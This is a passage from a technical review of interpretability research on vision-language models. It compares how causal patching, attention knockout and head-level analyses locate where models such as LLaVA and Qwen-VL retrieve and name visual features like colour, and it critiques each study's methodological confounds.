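Basu and colleagues studied questions that combine a picture with a stored fact. For a photograph of the Space Needle, they might ask "Which city is this building located in?" Their dataset, VQA-Constraints, contains 9,700 such questions and marks the words that refer to something in the image, here "this building". They took some questions from an existing general-knowledge dataset. The others were text questions about films, people and places, and the researchers found pictures to go with them. GPT-4 marked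 most of the words, and the researchers checked and corrected its work.

Basu and colleagues first added noise to all 576 of LLaVA's visual tokens and to the words that referred to the image. Restoring MLP or attention outputs at one position at a time did not recover the answer, even when they restored ten layers together. They attribute this to the large amount of noise.

The number of positions they restored probably mattered too. Bhutani and colleagues degraded photographs and then restored visual tokens in order of their estimated influence on the answer. In four VLMs, restoring 12 to 23 tokens in the image encoder recovered half as much as restoring all of them. Restoring tokens in random order required four to fifteen times as many. If the same holds in the language model, restoring one token among hundreds of noisy ones would recover little.

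Other results also suggest that corrupting the image with noise can reveal influential components if the patch is large enough. Liu, Zhong and colleagues added enough noise to all the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, and still found many influential components when they restored each one whole. Li and colleagues also used noise and restored positions in groups. Basu and colleagues' failure to recover the answer therefore doesn't show that the blocks they tested are unimportant.

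They next kept the photograph unchanged and replaced words in the question. "Which city is this building located in?" became a question about the Taj Mahal, which the model could answer without the image. They then restored outputs from the original run and measured the probability of "Seattle". Restoring MLP blocks in layers 1 to 4 had strong effects, even one layer at a time. Restoring attention modules in the early layers had weaker effects, which were clearer with three layers restored together.

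For comparison, they ran a text-only model with the same architecture as LLaVA's language model on text versions of some of the questions. In that model, the important MLP blocks were in layers 4 to 7, and the effects appeared only when they restored at least five layers together. They concluded that VLMs retrieve stored information in earlier layers than language models do.

The word replacement may have produced much of this difference. Because the question cannot affect LLaVA's visual tokens, their vectors are identical in the two runs, and restoring them changes nothing. The method therefore cannot detect an MLP block that processes the image at these positions, however important that block is.

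The runs differ in the phrase "this building" and everything the model computes from it. If a patch restores the meaning of that phrase in an early layer, later attention modules can retrieve the building's identity from the image. The early MLP block would then score highly even if it had no information about the Space Needle. Keeping the question and replacing the photograph with one of the Taj Mahal would test this. If the MLP blocks in layers 1 to 4 still had the largest effects, they would be processing information from the image.

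The comparison with the text-only model has a similar problem. A model has to recognise the name "Space Needle" from several tokens, while "this building" is two common words. This difference alone could explain why the important layers came later in the text-only model.

Basu and colleagues also estimated how much information attention carries from the phrase to the question's last token. Their estimate for LLaVA was highest in layers 16 and 17, close to V-SEAM's attention peak. They calculated it from attention weights and value vectors without intervening on the model, so it does not show that the answer depends on this transfer. Even so, the weaker effect of early attention in the patching experiment is little evidence about attention later in the network.

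### Swapping a face or a name

In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) compare changing the image with changing the words more closely. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on profiles of invented people. In one test, they asked "Where does this person live?" and swapped the photograph for one of another person. In the other, they named the person in the question and swapped the name. They restored outputs at groups of positions and measured the log probability of the full answer.

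In one study, swapping the photograph produced the largest MLP effects at the visual tokens in layers 7 to 12, while swapping the name produced them at the name in layers 0 to 5. Golovanevsky and colleagues found a similar shift, with middle MLP layers standing out when they changed the image and early to middle layers when they changed the text.

These results support the suspicion that the early layers that Basu and colleagues found reflect the processing of words. Ko and colleagues changed more than the corruption, since their two questions identify the person in different ways and the peaks are at different positions. But when they changed the photograph, a question that refers to it gave a later MLP peak.

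### When the type of corruption matters less

Different corruptions can also lead to nearly the same result. Bhutani and colleagues blurred photographs, darkened them or added pixel noise, each strong enough to reduce accuracy by about 15 percentage points. In seven VLMs, they then restored all the visual tokens at one layer of the language model and looked for the layer after which this recovered less than half as many answers as restoring them at the input. For a given model, that layer differed between the three corruptions by at most 1.44 layers on one benchmark and 1.10 on GQA.

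Pixel noise therefore need not distort the result, at least if it is no stronger than the other types of damage. However, all three corruptions degrade the whole photograph, and none changes just one property, such as colour. Bhutani and colleagues also restored whole states, so their result does not show whether the balance between attention and MLP blocks stays the same across corruptions.

Scores for individual tokens vary more. For LLaVA-1.5, Kumar S and colleagues found an average top score of 0.95 with one kind of noise and 0.64 with blur. For Qwen-2.5, blur gave the higher score, 0.80 versus 0.54. Noise also made the scores less stable. Across repeated runs, LLaVA's score had a standard deviation of 0.37 with noise and 0.003 with blur, so a map from a single draw of noise may be unreliable.

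For some questions, researchers can avoid damaged or generated images. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses mirror images for questions whose answer is "left" or "right", and keeps only pairs for which the model answers both versions correctly. Mirroring reverses the answer without changing the objects or their colours, so studies of colour still need an edited image or a second photograph.

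### Which differences can corruption explain?

The studies also differ in what they restored and how they measured the effect:

| Study and model | Corruption | What they restored | Metric | What looked causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Nanda, GPT-2 XL | noise on the subject | MLP outputs at the subject's last token | probability, logit difference | MLP blocks around layer 16 |
| Zhang and Nanda, GPT-2 XL | replaced subject | the same | the same | only a weak MLP peak |
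| Palit and colleagues, BLIP | noise on image vectors | whole state of one token | recovery rate in probability | last layers, block unknown |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues, BLIP | noise on the image | MLP and attention outputs at question tokens | gain in probability | last MLP layers |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues, BLIP | paired photographs | the same | the same | middle MLP layers |
| Basu and colleagues, LLaVA | noise on visual tokens and words | MLP and attention outputs, one position at a time | gain in probability | neither |
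| Basu and colleagues, LLaVA | replaced words | the same | the same | MLP layers 1 to 4, weaker early attention |
| Ko and colleagues, LLaVA | swapped photograph | MLP and attention outputs, by group of positions | gain in log probability | MLP layers 7 to 12 at visual tokens, later attention at the last token |
| Wang and colleagues, LLaVA | repainted region | MLP and attention outputs at text positions | gain in the correct logit | at the last token, attention in layer 16 and MLP in layer 18 |

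The type of corruption best explains why the last MLP layers in BLIP look causal in some tests and the middle ones in others, because Golovanevsky and colleagues kept the model, the restored outputs and the metric the same. It probably also explains much of why Basu and colleagues found layers 1 to 4 to be causal in LLaVA, while Ko and colleagues found layers 7 to 12. Both studies asked the model for stored facts, but Basu's team changed the words and Ko's team changed the picture.

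It is still unknown whether V-SEAM's order of peaks depends on the type of corruption, because none of these studies repeated its patches on the same questions with a different one. If attention still peaked before the MLP blocks at the last token when researchers used noise, a second photograph or a changed colour word in the question, the order would probably not depend on how Wang and colleagues edited the images.

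The type of corruption does little to explain why Ko and colleagues found MLP blocks acting before attention while Wang and colleagues found the reverse in V-SEAM, because both studies kept the question and changed the picture. However, one study asked about something visible, a shirt's colour, and the other about something the picture doesn't show, a person's home city. The MLP effect also peaks at the visual tokens in Ko and colleagues' study and at the last token in V-SEAM, so both findings could correctly describe different stages in the same model.

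## At which token positions does the visual cue sit, and when does it reach the answer?

Ko and colleagues report MLP effects at the visual tokens, while V-SEAM reports them at the last token. If these are successive stages of one process, the relevant information should move from the visual tokens to the last token. To find out which positions hold it at each layer, researchers have removed visual tokens, blocked attention between positions, and patched one group of positions at a time.

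### How closely the cue follows the object

Neo and colleagues tested whether information about an object stays at the visual tokens that cover it. They chose simple photographs with a small object, about 2–4% of the picture, and kept those in which the model recognised the object but failed to do so once noise covered it. They then replaced groups of visual tokens with an average token before the language model's first layer. For a third test, they wrote questions such as "What is on the bed?" for 100 other images. These are the shares of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers that became wrong:

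| Tokens replaced (average number) | "Describe the image" | "Is there a [object] in this image?" | "What is on the bed?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Tokens with the highest attribution scores (40) | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random tokens (40) | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Tokens with unusually long vectors (3.1) | 5.1% | 0% | 3.3% |

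The percentages in the first two tests match whole numbers of images out of 39 or 41, so they probably come from about 40 photographs, although 4,318 passed the filters. The difference between the object's region and random tokens is still very large, and a second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern.

Also replacing the adjacent tokens more than doubled the losses. So some usable information about the object lies just outside its outline, perhaps because the image encoder has already mixed neighbouring patches. The few tokens with unusually long vectors made little difference, although other researchers had suggested that they might store global features of the picture.

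A word that the logit lens decodes from a visual token may not affect the answer. Neo and colleagues sometimes found numbers at background tokens, possibly counts of the objects in the picture. Removing those tokens did not change the model's description.

Kumar S and colleagues found only a weak link between a token's causal score and its overlap with the object, which seems to contradict this. In CLIP, the correlation was 0.062 across 100 samples, and it stayed low in every encoder layer, rising slightly towards the end. The flaw in their overlap measure cannot explain the highly ranked tokens that did not touch the object at all.

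Kumar S and colleagues restored tokens inside the image encoder, where later layers can still move the restored information to any other patch, while Neo and colleagues removed tokens after the encoder had finished. A background patch could influence the answer because the encoder later combines its content with that of the shirt's patches. When the language model receives the visual tokens, most of what it needs to name an object could still be in the tokens at or next to the object.

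### Blocking attention between positions

Removing a token shows that the model needs it but not where its information goes. For that, researchers use attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues developed for text-only models in 2023. An attention head turns a matching score s(i, j) into a weight:

A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, i))]

Researchers stop position i from attending to position j by setting s(i, j) to minus infinity. The weight becomes zero, and the other weights grow to add up to 1. Suppose the last token's attention weights are 0.5 on the shirt, 0.3 on the question and 0.2 on everything else. Blocking the shirt raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The block stops information from moving directly from j to i in the chosen layers, but it doesn't remove information that has already reached i or stop more from arriving through a third position.

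Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied this method to four LLaVA models and six types of GQA question, averaging 920 questions per type. One type asks the model to choose an attribute, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" They used only questions the model answered correctly. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the proportional change in the probability of the answer.

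In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, blocking the question tokens from attending to the image in layers 0 to 4 lowered this probability by about 60% on average. Most of that drop came from patches outside the objects mentioned in the question. Blocking the same attention around layer 10 lowered the probability by about 21% for four of the six types, mainly because of the objects' own patches. In the middle layers, blocking the last token from attending to the question lowered it by up to 30%. Blocking the last token from attending to the image had almost no effect, apart from a slight one on questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?"

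Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question's token positions receive information first from the whole picture and then from the relevant objects, and that the last token gets its information from the question. The other three models behaved similarly, although the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B used less information from the rest of the picture in the early layers. The layer numbers are approximate because a block centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14.

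They also applied the logit lens to the last token. In the middle layers, the probability of the lower-case answer rose from almost zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the question type. It then fell, and the capitalised form replaced it after about layer 20.

This matters for V-SEAM, whose prompts ask for "Yes" or "No". If a late MLP block only turns "yes" into "Yes" and "no" into "No", restoring its clean output can raise the logit of the correct answer and give the block a high causal score, even though an earlier component determined the answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether attention or MLP blocks change the capitalisation, so this is only a possibility. Adding up the probabilities of both spellings would remove the problem.

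### A direct route from the object

Neo and colleagues used attention knockout on their 100 hand-picked images and found a different route. They blocked about ten layers of LLaVA-1.5 at a time. Performance fell to 82% of its normal level when the last token could not attend to the object and the adjacent tokens in layers 15 to 24. The same block had no effect in layers 1 to 10. Blocking the rest of the picture had its largest effect in these early layers, where performance fell to 88%.

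The last token therefore seems to get information about the object directly from the visual tokens in the middle and late layers. Information about the object must also reach it through other positions, because when Neo and colleagues blocked the direct route in every layer, performance only fell to 0.67 and most of the correct answers remained.

They also tested Basu and colleagues' suggestion that the model may summarise the picture in the last visual tokens. Blocking the last row of visual tokens from all the others, in any range of layers, had no effect on performance, so LLaVA-1.5 does not need such a summary for simple questions about objects.

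### The route depends on the question

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* offers an explanation for the disagreement. Its researchers took pairs of images that gave different answers to the same question. While the model processed one image, they replaced the vectors at the question's positions, in every layer, with those from the run on the other image. The question and the visual tokens then supported different answers. The last token was not part of the patch. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B:

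| Task | Images | Answer followed the question's positions | Answer followed the visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | drawn shapes | 0% | 100% |
| Recognising an object | photographs | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Relation between two objects | drawn shapes | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Relation between two objects | photographs | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Position in the image | drawn shapes | 0% | 100% |
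| Position in the image | photographs | 89.9% | 10.1% |

When the model had to name an object, information passed directly from the visual tokens to the last token. When it had to relate two objects, the information went to the question tokens first. When it had to say where an object was, the information took either route, perhaps because a photograph contains other things and the model has to identify the right object before it can give its location.

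The prompt's format also mattered. When the researchers listed the permitted answers in the shape-naming task, patching the question's positions began to change the answer. Rewording the question without changing its meaning did not have this effect. This fits the two knockout studies. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types list two options, while Neo and colleagues asked open questions and began the model's reply with "It is a".

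The same researchers show why knockouts are a poor guide to the route a model normally uses. When they stopped the last token from attending to the image in every layer, Qwen3-VL-4B named objects as well as before, although patching had shown that the last token normally reads the object's identity directly from the image positions. They then gave the model an image of random noise and replaced the vectors at the question's positions with those from a run on the real image. The model correctly named every drawn shape and 81.9% of the objects in photographs. The question's positions evidently hold a copy of the object's identity, which the model can use when the last token cannot attend to the image or the image contains no useful information.

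A small loss after a knockout is therefore weak evidence against a route, including the direct route from image to last token that Zhang and colleagues tested. Large losses can also mislead. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking question tokens from attending to the image reduced shape-naming accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the same as without an image. Yet patching pointed to the direct route in this model too. Perhaps question tokens that cannot attend to any image take on unusual values that disrupt the last token.

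V-SEAM's questions resemble the cases where the information passes through the question tokens. "Is the shirt red?" requires the model to compare a colour in the picture with a word, and the prompt lists both answers. "What colour is the shirt?" is closer to naming an object, so the last token may read the colour directly from the picture. None of these experiments tested both forms on the same pictures of shirts.

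### Which positions matter for attention and for MLP blocks

Attention knockout cannot compare attention with MLP blocks because it only changes attention. Li and colleagues compared them by separately patching attention outputs, MLP outputs and the whole residual stream in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. They used 500 photographs from COCO and asked about objects that were present, with questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?" They corrupted each photograph with Gaussian noise, then restored one kind of activation in one layer at one of seven groups of token positions.

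Three of the groups divide the visual tokens into those before the object, those that show it, and those after it. Another three divide the text into the words nearest the image, the object's name, and the later words. The last token forms a group by itself. Recovery was strongest in these places:

| Activation restored | Positions and layers with the strongest effects |
|---|---|
| Attention outputs | the last token in the middle layers |
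| MLP outputs | the object's visual tokens in the early layers, its name in the middle layers, the last token in the late layers |
| Residual stream | the visual tokens in layers 0 to 10, the last token in layers 18 to 31 |

The attention results agree with V-SEAM, in which attention at the last token peaks in layer 16 of LLaVA. Li and colleagues also measured attention weights on 3,000 questions and found that the last token's attention to the object and its name rose sharply around layer 15.

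The effect of MLP blocks depends on the token position. The early effect at the visual tokens resembles the one Ko and colleagues found in layers 7 to 12, and the late effect at the last token resembles the one reported in V-SEAM. Studies that report effects in early MLP blocks and studies that report them in late ones can therefore both be right about the same model. Some MLP blocks have large effects before the last token has received the information it needs, so it is hard to treat producing the answer as the general function of MLP blocks.

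Li and colleagues propose that early MLP blocks build local representations of the object, middle blocks combine these with its name, and late blocks accumulate information for the task. Recovery rates do not show this, because an MLP block at the object's name could be either combining picture and text or only strengthening a match that attention has already made.

Restoring an object's visual tokens may change dozens of vectors, whereas restoring the last token changes one, so it is safer to compare attention with MLP blocks within a group of tokens than to compare scores between groups. The correct answer was also always "yes", so a block that makes "yes" more likely whenever a picture is free of noise would get a high score even if it had no information about the dog. Adding questions about absent objects would help identify such a block.

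### Replacing the last token or the whole sequence

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, report patching results that seem to show that the last token is unimportant. They tested ten VLMs on pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and ran patching experiments on nine of them, using 100 pictures per model. They ran each model on the blue banana and inserted activations from a run on a yellow one, with the same question in both runs. They then counted how often the answer changed from the colour in the picture to the usual colour.

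Patching the last token changed 0–1% of the answers in this way, while patching every position in the same layer changed 60–84%. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that last-token patching, a standard method for text-only models, fails in VLMs because the visual information is spread over many tokens. They also treat the success of the full patch as evidence that the chosen layer causes the answer.

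The full patch cannot support this second claim. The computation after layer l depends only on the vectors at that layer. If all of them come from the yellow-banana run, the rest of the computation is identical to that run, and the model must predict the same first word. This would be true at layer 2 or layer 30. The 60–84% is just the share of pictures for which the model says "blue" for the blue banana and "yellow" for the yellow one.

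None of the 900 full patches changed an answer in the opposite direction, which is unsurprising for the same reason. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues see this as confirmation that the effect works in one direction, but the inserted activations always came from a picture with the usual colour.

Replacing only the visual tokens left the question's vectors from the run on the blue banana in place, yet in seven of the nine models the number of changed answers was within two of the number for the full patch. Replacing only the text tokens changed 0–2% of answers. So at the patched layer, the information that determines which colour the model names was still at the visual tokens, and later layers went on to use it.

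Qwen2-VL and the 8B version of InternVL2 were partial exceptions. In Qwen2-VL, the full patch changed 82 answers, the visual tokens alone changed 57, and the text tokens alone changed none. About 25 answers therefore changed only when the researchers replaced both groups. In these cases, the text positions had probably already received some information about the blue banana, enough to preserve the answer when the visual tokens changed but not enough to determine it alone.

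Patching the last token failed because of the layer the researchers chose, where that token's vector probably did not yet contain the answer. In examples from three of the models, they patched layer 12 of LLaVA-1.5, layer 18 of Qwen2-VL and layer 19 of InternVL2. Using the logit lens, they found that the colour in the picture first takes a stable lead over the usual colour at the last token slightly later, on average at layers 13.5, 19.8 and 21.2 respectively.

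The depth at which the visual cue reaches the answer varies considerably between models. In DeepSeek-Janus, the visual colour took the lead 36% of the way through the network, compared with 71% in Qwen2-VL. *Process-then-Retrieve* likewise reports that Qwen2-VL and PaliGemma-3B attend significantly to the image only in their final layers.

### When patching the last token works

Last-token patching always succeeds at the final layer, because replacing the last token's final vector produces the other run's answer. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) traced how the effect develops in the 36-layer Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed the model a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?"

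The researchers patched the whole residual stream from one run into another at the colon where the model begins its answer. The two runs differed in both the image and the question, and the researchers arranged the letters so that each kind of transferred information would produce a different answer. The model would give the letter from the other run if the patch carried the finished answer, or the letter at the transferred location in its own image if the patch carried only a location.

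Patching the last token at layers up to 20 left at least 99.6% of the answers unchanged. In layers 23 to 29, the patch made the model look at the location from the other run and answer with the letter its own image had there. From layer 30 onward, the model gave the other run's letter in at least 95% of cases. In layers 23 to 29, then, the last token held a pointer to the part of the image where the answer was, rather than the visual cue or the answer itself.

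Gandikota and colleagues found the pointer in layers 16 to 20, at the word that names the shape, before it appeared at the last token, although patching at that word had a weaker effect. Attention then carried the pointer to the colon, where the model used it to read the letter from the visual tokens. In this task, the question's positions supply the location and the visual tokens supply the content, so both routes from the knockout studies contribute to the answer.

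The last token can also be a good place to patch when the question differs between the runs. Lietzow and colleagues used the same image with different questions, and patching the last token in the second half of the network flipped answers. The difference between the runs started in the question's words and had to reach the last token.

V-SEAM's patches could not have detected a pointer like the one in Qwen3-VL. Wang and colleagues changed the shirt's color but not its location, so a vector that encoded only the location would be the same in both runs. An attention module that supplied only the location would therefore score zero, even if the model could not answer without that module.

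## Which attention heads and MLP neurons fetch and name a colour?

Recolouring an object can reveal the components that carry its colour, but to find those that only encode its location, researchers also have to move objects. They have to score attention heads individually, because an attention module's output is the sum of heads that may do different jobs. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, did this in Qwen2-VL-7B, a 28-layer VLM, with simple pictures of coloured shapes.

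### Swapping two objects

Suppose a picture shows an orange triangle on the left and a purple triangle on the right, and the model has to continue "There is an orange triangle and a". The correct next word is "purple". To produce it, the model must identify the object the sentence hasn't mentioned and then find its colour.

To look for heads that encode location, the researchers made a second picture with the two objects swapped and kept the prompt the same. The correct answer is "purple" for both pictures. They then copied one head's output at the last token from the swapped run into the original run. If the head carries only the colour purple, nothing changes. If it carries the location of the missing object, it now points to the left, where the original picture has the orange triangle. Later heads should then fetch that triangle's colour, and the model should answer "orange". Because "orange"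 is wrong for both pictures, a shift towards it cannot come from copying a finished answer.

The test for heads that carry colour left the objects in place and changed the colour of the missing one, for example from purple to pink. A head that carries the colour should push the answer towards "pink", while a head that carries only the location should have no effect.

In both conditions, the mediation score of a head is

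s = [ℓ_patched(a\*) − ℓ_patched(a)] − [ℓ_clean(a\*) − ℓ_clean(a)]

Here a is the original answer and a\* is the answer that the hypothesis predicts. If "orange" is 3 logits below "purple" in the clean run and 0.5 below after the patch, the score is 2.5, even though the model still answers "purple". The researchers averaged the score over 50 samples per condition. They copied altered activations into a clean run, which is a form of noising, so the method can miss heads that have a backup.

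The heads with high scores for location were mainly in layers 18 to 21, and those with high scores for colour were mainly in layers 21 to 27. Their attention weights fit these roles. Just before the model described an object, the location heads attended mostly to the words for the previous object in the prompt, and the colour heads attended mostly to the image patches of the object it was about to describe.

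In a later version, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, added an earlier set of heads and revised the layer ranges. They call the vector that stands for an object's place a position ID. For Qwen2-VL, the account is now as follows:

| Heads | Outputs copied into the original run | Predicted answer | Main layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval: find the place of the object in the prompt | at the words for that object, from the swapped picture | "orange" | 12 to 16 |
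| ID selection: choose the place of the missing object | at the last token, from the swapped picture | "orange" | 18 to 19 |
| Feature retrieval: fetch the colour from that place | at the last token, from the picture with the pink triangle | "pink" | 20 to 27 |

The same analysis covered seven models: Qwen2-VL, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision. The general order recurred, but the strength of the effects varied. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the best feature-retrieval heads scored roughly 1.2 logits and the best ID-selection heads only about 0.25. The evidence for a separate location step is therefore weaker in this model, which is the one V-SEAM studied.

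### Do the colour heads use the location?

The first version tested this by editing keys, the vectors that determine how much attention each image patch receives. The researchers calculated the average difference between the keys of objects at two places, A and B. They added this difference to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from those of the object at B, then had the model complete a sentence about the colour of one of the shapes. With this edit in the layers that contain the colour heads, the model named the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases. Editing earlier layers was far less effective.

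This is the best evidence for the account. Keys affect where a head attends but not what it copies from each patch, so the edit changed the answer by redirecting attention. The 2026 version used a direct request for the colour, which is closer to V-SEAM's questions, and reports that a similar edit was highly effective in six models.

Assouel and colleagues also tested the models on realistic computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals. For each set of heads separately, they replaced the estimated position ID of one animal with that of the other. This steered the answer to the intended animal in more than 79% of cases for every model and every set. However, those results come from the best combination of edit strength and number of heads, after trying many of each, with strengths up to around 100 times the estimated difference between the two IDs. The result shows that researchers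 can steer the models through these heads. It is weaker evidence that the models process ordinary inputs the same way, because a strong edit can move a head's output far outside its usual range.

VLMs often confuse objects that share colours or shapes, partly because their location heads give poor signals. LLaVA-1.5-7B described the missing object correctly in 70.3% of pictures with distinctive objects but in only 27.5% of pictures with overlapping features. Assouel and colleagues took the average outputs of the ID-selection heads from successful runs on distinctive objects and inserted them into runs on the harder pictures. This raised LLaVA's accuracy to 32.1%, closing only about a ninth of the gap. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same procedure raised accuracy from 69.0% to 80.1%, closing half of the gap.

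The evidence that models need these heads comes from a counting task. The researchers ranked all 2,560 heads of Qwen2.5-VL-32B by their highest score in any of the three conditions. Counting accuracy fell to 0% when they set the outputs of the top 250 heads to zero, but stayed near 70% when they removed the 500 lowest-ranked heads. However, the model also had to list the objects and give the total in a fixed format, and removing a tenth of its heads, including some of the most influential, could damage those abilities too. The experiment does not test whether the model can still name a colour without the top 250 heads.

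Papers also disagree about how much the location signals in the language model matter. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models* likewise reports that middle layers represent spatial relations at the visual tokens of objects, but it concludes that this mechanism has only a secondary effect on predictions and that most spatial information comes from the image encoder. Both accounts could be right if the heads in the language model mainly select and use locations that the encoder has already supplied.

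### An earlier account of colour questions

In 2024, Yu and Ananiadou compared how LLaVA answers questions about an object's colour from a picture with how the model answers when a sentence states the colour. They concluded that the two processes are similar, with the picture serving as context much as the sentence does. In their account, attention heads match the object in the question with positions that contain features of that object, and copy the colour from there. They also concluded that training on images strengthened abilities that Vicuna, LLaVA's language model, already had.

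In both accounts, attention heads fetch the colour, but they find it differently. For Yu and Ananiadou, the heads match on content, such as features of a dog. In the position-ID account, a content match at the words in the prompt first gives the object's location, and later heads use that location to find the colour. If a photograph contains a single dog, both mechanisms lead to the same patches and the same answer. Pictures with several objects can distinguish the two accounts, and the key-swapping results favour matching by location, at least for simple shapes.

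Neither account shows that attention heads name the colour without MLP blocks. Assouel and colleagues scored only attention heads, and a head's score includes the effects of later MLP blocks. An MLP block in layer 23 could therefore be turning the output of a head in layer 22 into the word "purple", which path patching could test.

### MLP neurons that turn visual features into words

An MLP block consists of thousands of neurons, each of which has an input vector w and an output vector u. In the simplest form of the block, its output for a vector x is

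m(x) = f(w₁ · x) u₁ + f(w₂ · x) u₂ + …

where f is the non-linear function. A neuron is active when x contains the pattern that its input vector detects, and it then adds a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream. Its direct contribution to the logit for "red" is its activation multiplied by the match between u and the unembedding vector for "red". If the activation is 3 and the match is 0.4, the neuron adds 1.2 to the logit, before the final normalisation.

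Schwettmann and colleagues found neurons of this kind in 2023. They connected an image encoder to a frozen language model, trained only on text, through a single linear projection. The projected image vectors did not yet correspond to words that described the picture, but some MLP neurons inside the language model responded to particular visual content and added the corresponding words to the residual stream. Intervening on these neurons changed the captions. The neurons must have learned their output words from text, so the frozen MLP blocks in InstructBLIP can plausibly also help to name what is in a picture.

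In 2024, Pan and colleagues developed a faster way to find such neurons without computing gradients, and applied it to VLMs. They also edited the neurons to change particular words in the models' captions.

These studies support part of the V-SEAM account, because they show MLP blocks turning visual features into words. But a neuron that writes "red" when it detects red features only names the colour. To answer V-SEAM's yes/no questions, the model may still need another component to determine whether "red" matches the question.

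### The same task in pictures and in text

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, searched for heads and MLP neurons together. They gave three VLMs (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) five tasks in two forms, one with an image and one with text containing the same information. One task was to name the colour of an object given its place in a scene. The others were counting, arithmetic, recalling facts about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene.

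For the text and image versions of each task, they estimated how much every head and every neuron at every position affected the logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one. Patching millions of components one by one would take too long, so they multiplied the change in each component's activation between two prompts with different answers by a gradient averaged over five points between those prompts. They then kept the highest-scoring components as a circuit and replaced the activations of all the others with their values from a prompt with a different answer. A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the logit difference it recovers, on a scale from 0% for a model with every component replaced to 100% for the full model. They chose the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, it contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, which have more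 positions to process.

They then divided each circuit into the parts at the image or the matching text, at the question, and at the last token. Swapping these parts between the two circuits tests whether they do equivalent work:

| Positions | Shared components, corrected for chance | Effect of swapping this part between the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Image or matching text | close to 0% | faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
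| Question | 12% | little change |
| Last token | 38% | little change |

The two forms therefore differ mainly in how the model processes the image. Once the information reaches the question and the last token, the model seems to handle it much the same way whether it came from a picture or a sentence. This agrees with Yu and Ananiadou's comparison and suggests that the model uses much of what V-SEAM found at the last token to answer questions in general.

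Since the overlap is low but the swaps still succeed, different components at the question's positions could do the same work. A circuit of heads and neurons that reproduces the answer therefore need not be the only one. The study also doesn't establish how attention and MLP blocks divide the work. Nikankin and colleagues calculated the overlap separately for heads and neurons, since there are far more neurons, but the percentages above are averages of the two. Their scores ignore sign, so a component that works against the correct answer can enter the circuit.

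### Moving late visual representations to earlier layers

In the same models, the vectors at the visual tokens became more similar to those of the matching text through the layers, but the similarity became high only late in the network, after much of the information had already moved to other positions. Nikankin and colleagues therefore tried back-patching. They ran the model once and stored the visual-token vectors from a layer in the second half. In a new run on the same image, they inserted these vectors into a layer in the first half, so that later positions could read the more word-like versions sooner.

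Accuracy on the image tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, about 32% of the gap between images and text. The gain on the colour task was below this average in all three models, at 0.6 points for Qwen2-VL, 1.5 for Gemma-3 and 4.0 for Pixtral. Pixtral's 17.8-point gain on judging mood raised the average. Without it, the average of the other fourteen results is about 3.7 points.

Back-patching gives the visual tokens extra computation, which might help by itself. As a control, the researchers also back-patched the text versions, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out a general benefit from more processing. They also chose the source and destination layers that worked best for each task, so one fixed setting would probably achieve smaller gains.

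The intervention moves whole vectors, which contain the outputs of both attention modules and MLP blocks. So it shows that later layers' processing at the visual tokens can be useful, but not whether the attention modules or the MLP blocks do that processing.

### How general are small sets of heads?

Most heads had little effect in the colour experiments, and researchers have since found a similar pattern in other visual tasks. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, looked for heads that help LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 give the coordinates of a box around an object. For comparison, they also asked the models whether the object was present.

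The experiment used 50 photographs and a copy of each with the object removed by an image editor. Each test copied one head's output from the run with the object into the run without it, at all the prompt's text positions. The head's score is a recovery rate based on perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct output a higher probability. The influential heads were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL3.5, and nearly all heads elsewhere scored close to zero.

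Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the two tasks depend on largely different heads. The ten most important heads for each task had only two in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL3.5. But the top 50 for each task in LLaVA-7B had 20 in common. That model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 50 would share about 2.4 on average. The actual overlap is about eight times that, which suggests that the tasks share a substantial set of heads alongside more specialised ones.

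Ablation supports the same conclusion. Removing the heads that mattered for recognising objects also greatly reduced the accuracy of the bounding boxes, while removing low-scoring heads had little effect. The researchers infer that the models first identify an object and then locate it. In the position-ID account, the model similarly uses an object's features to find its place.

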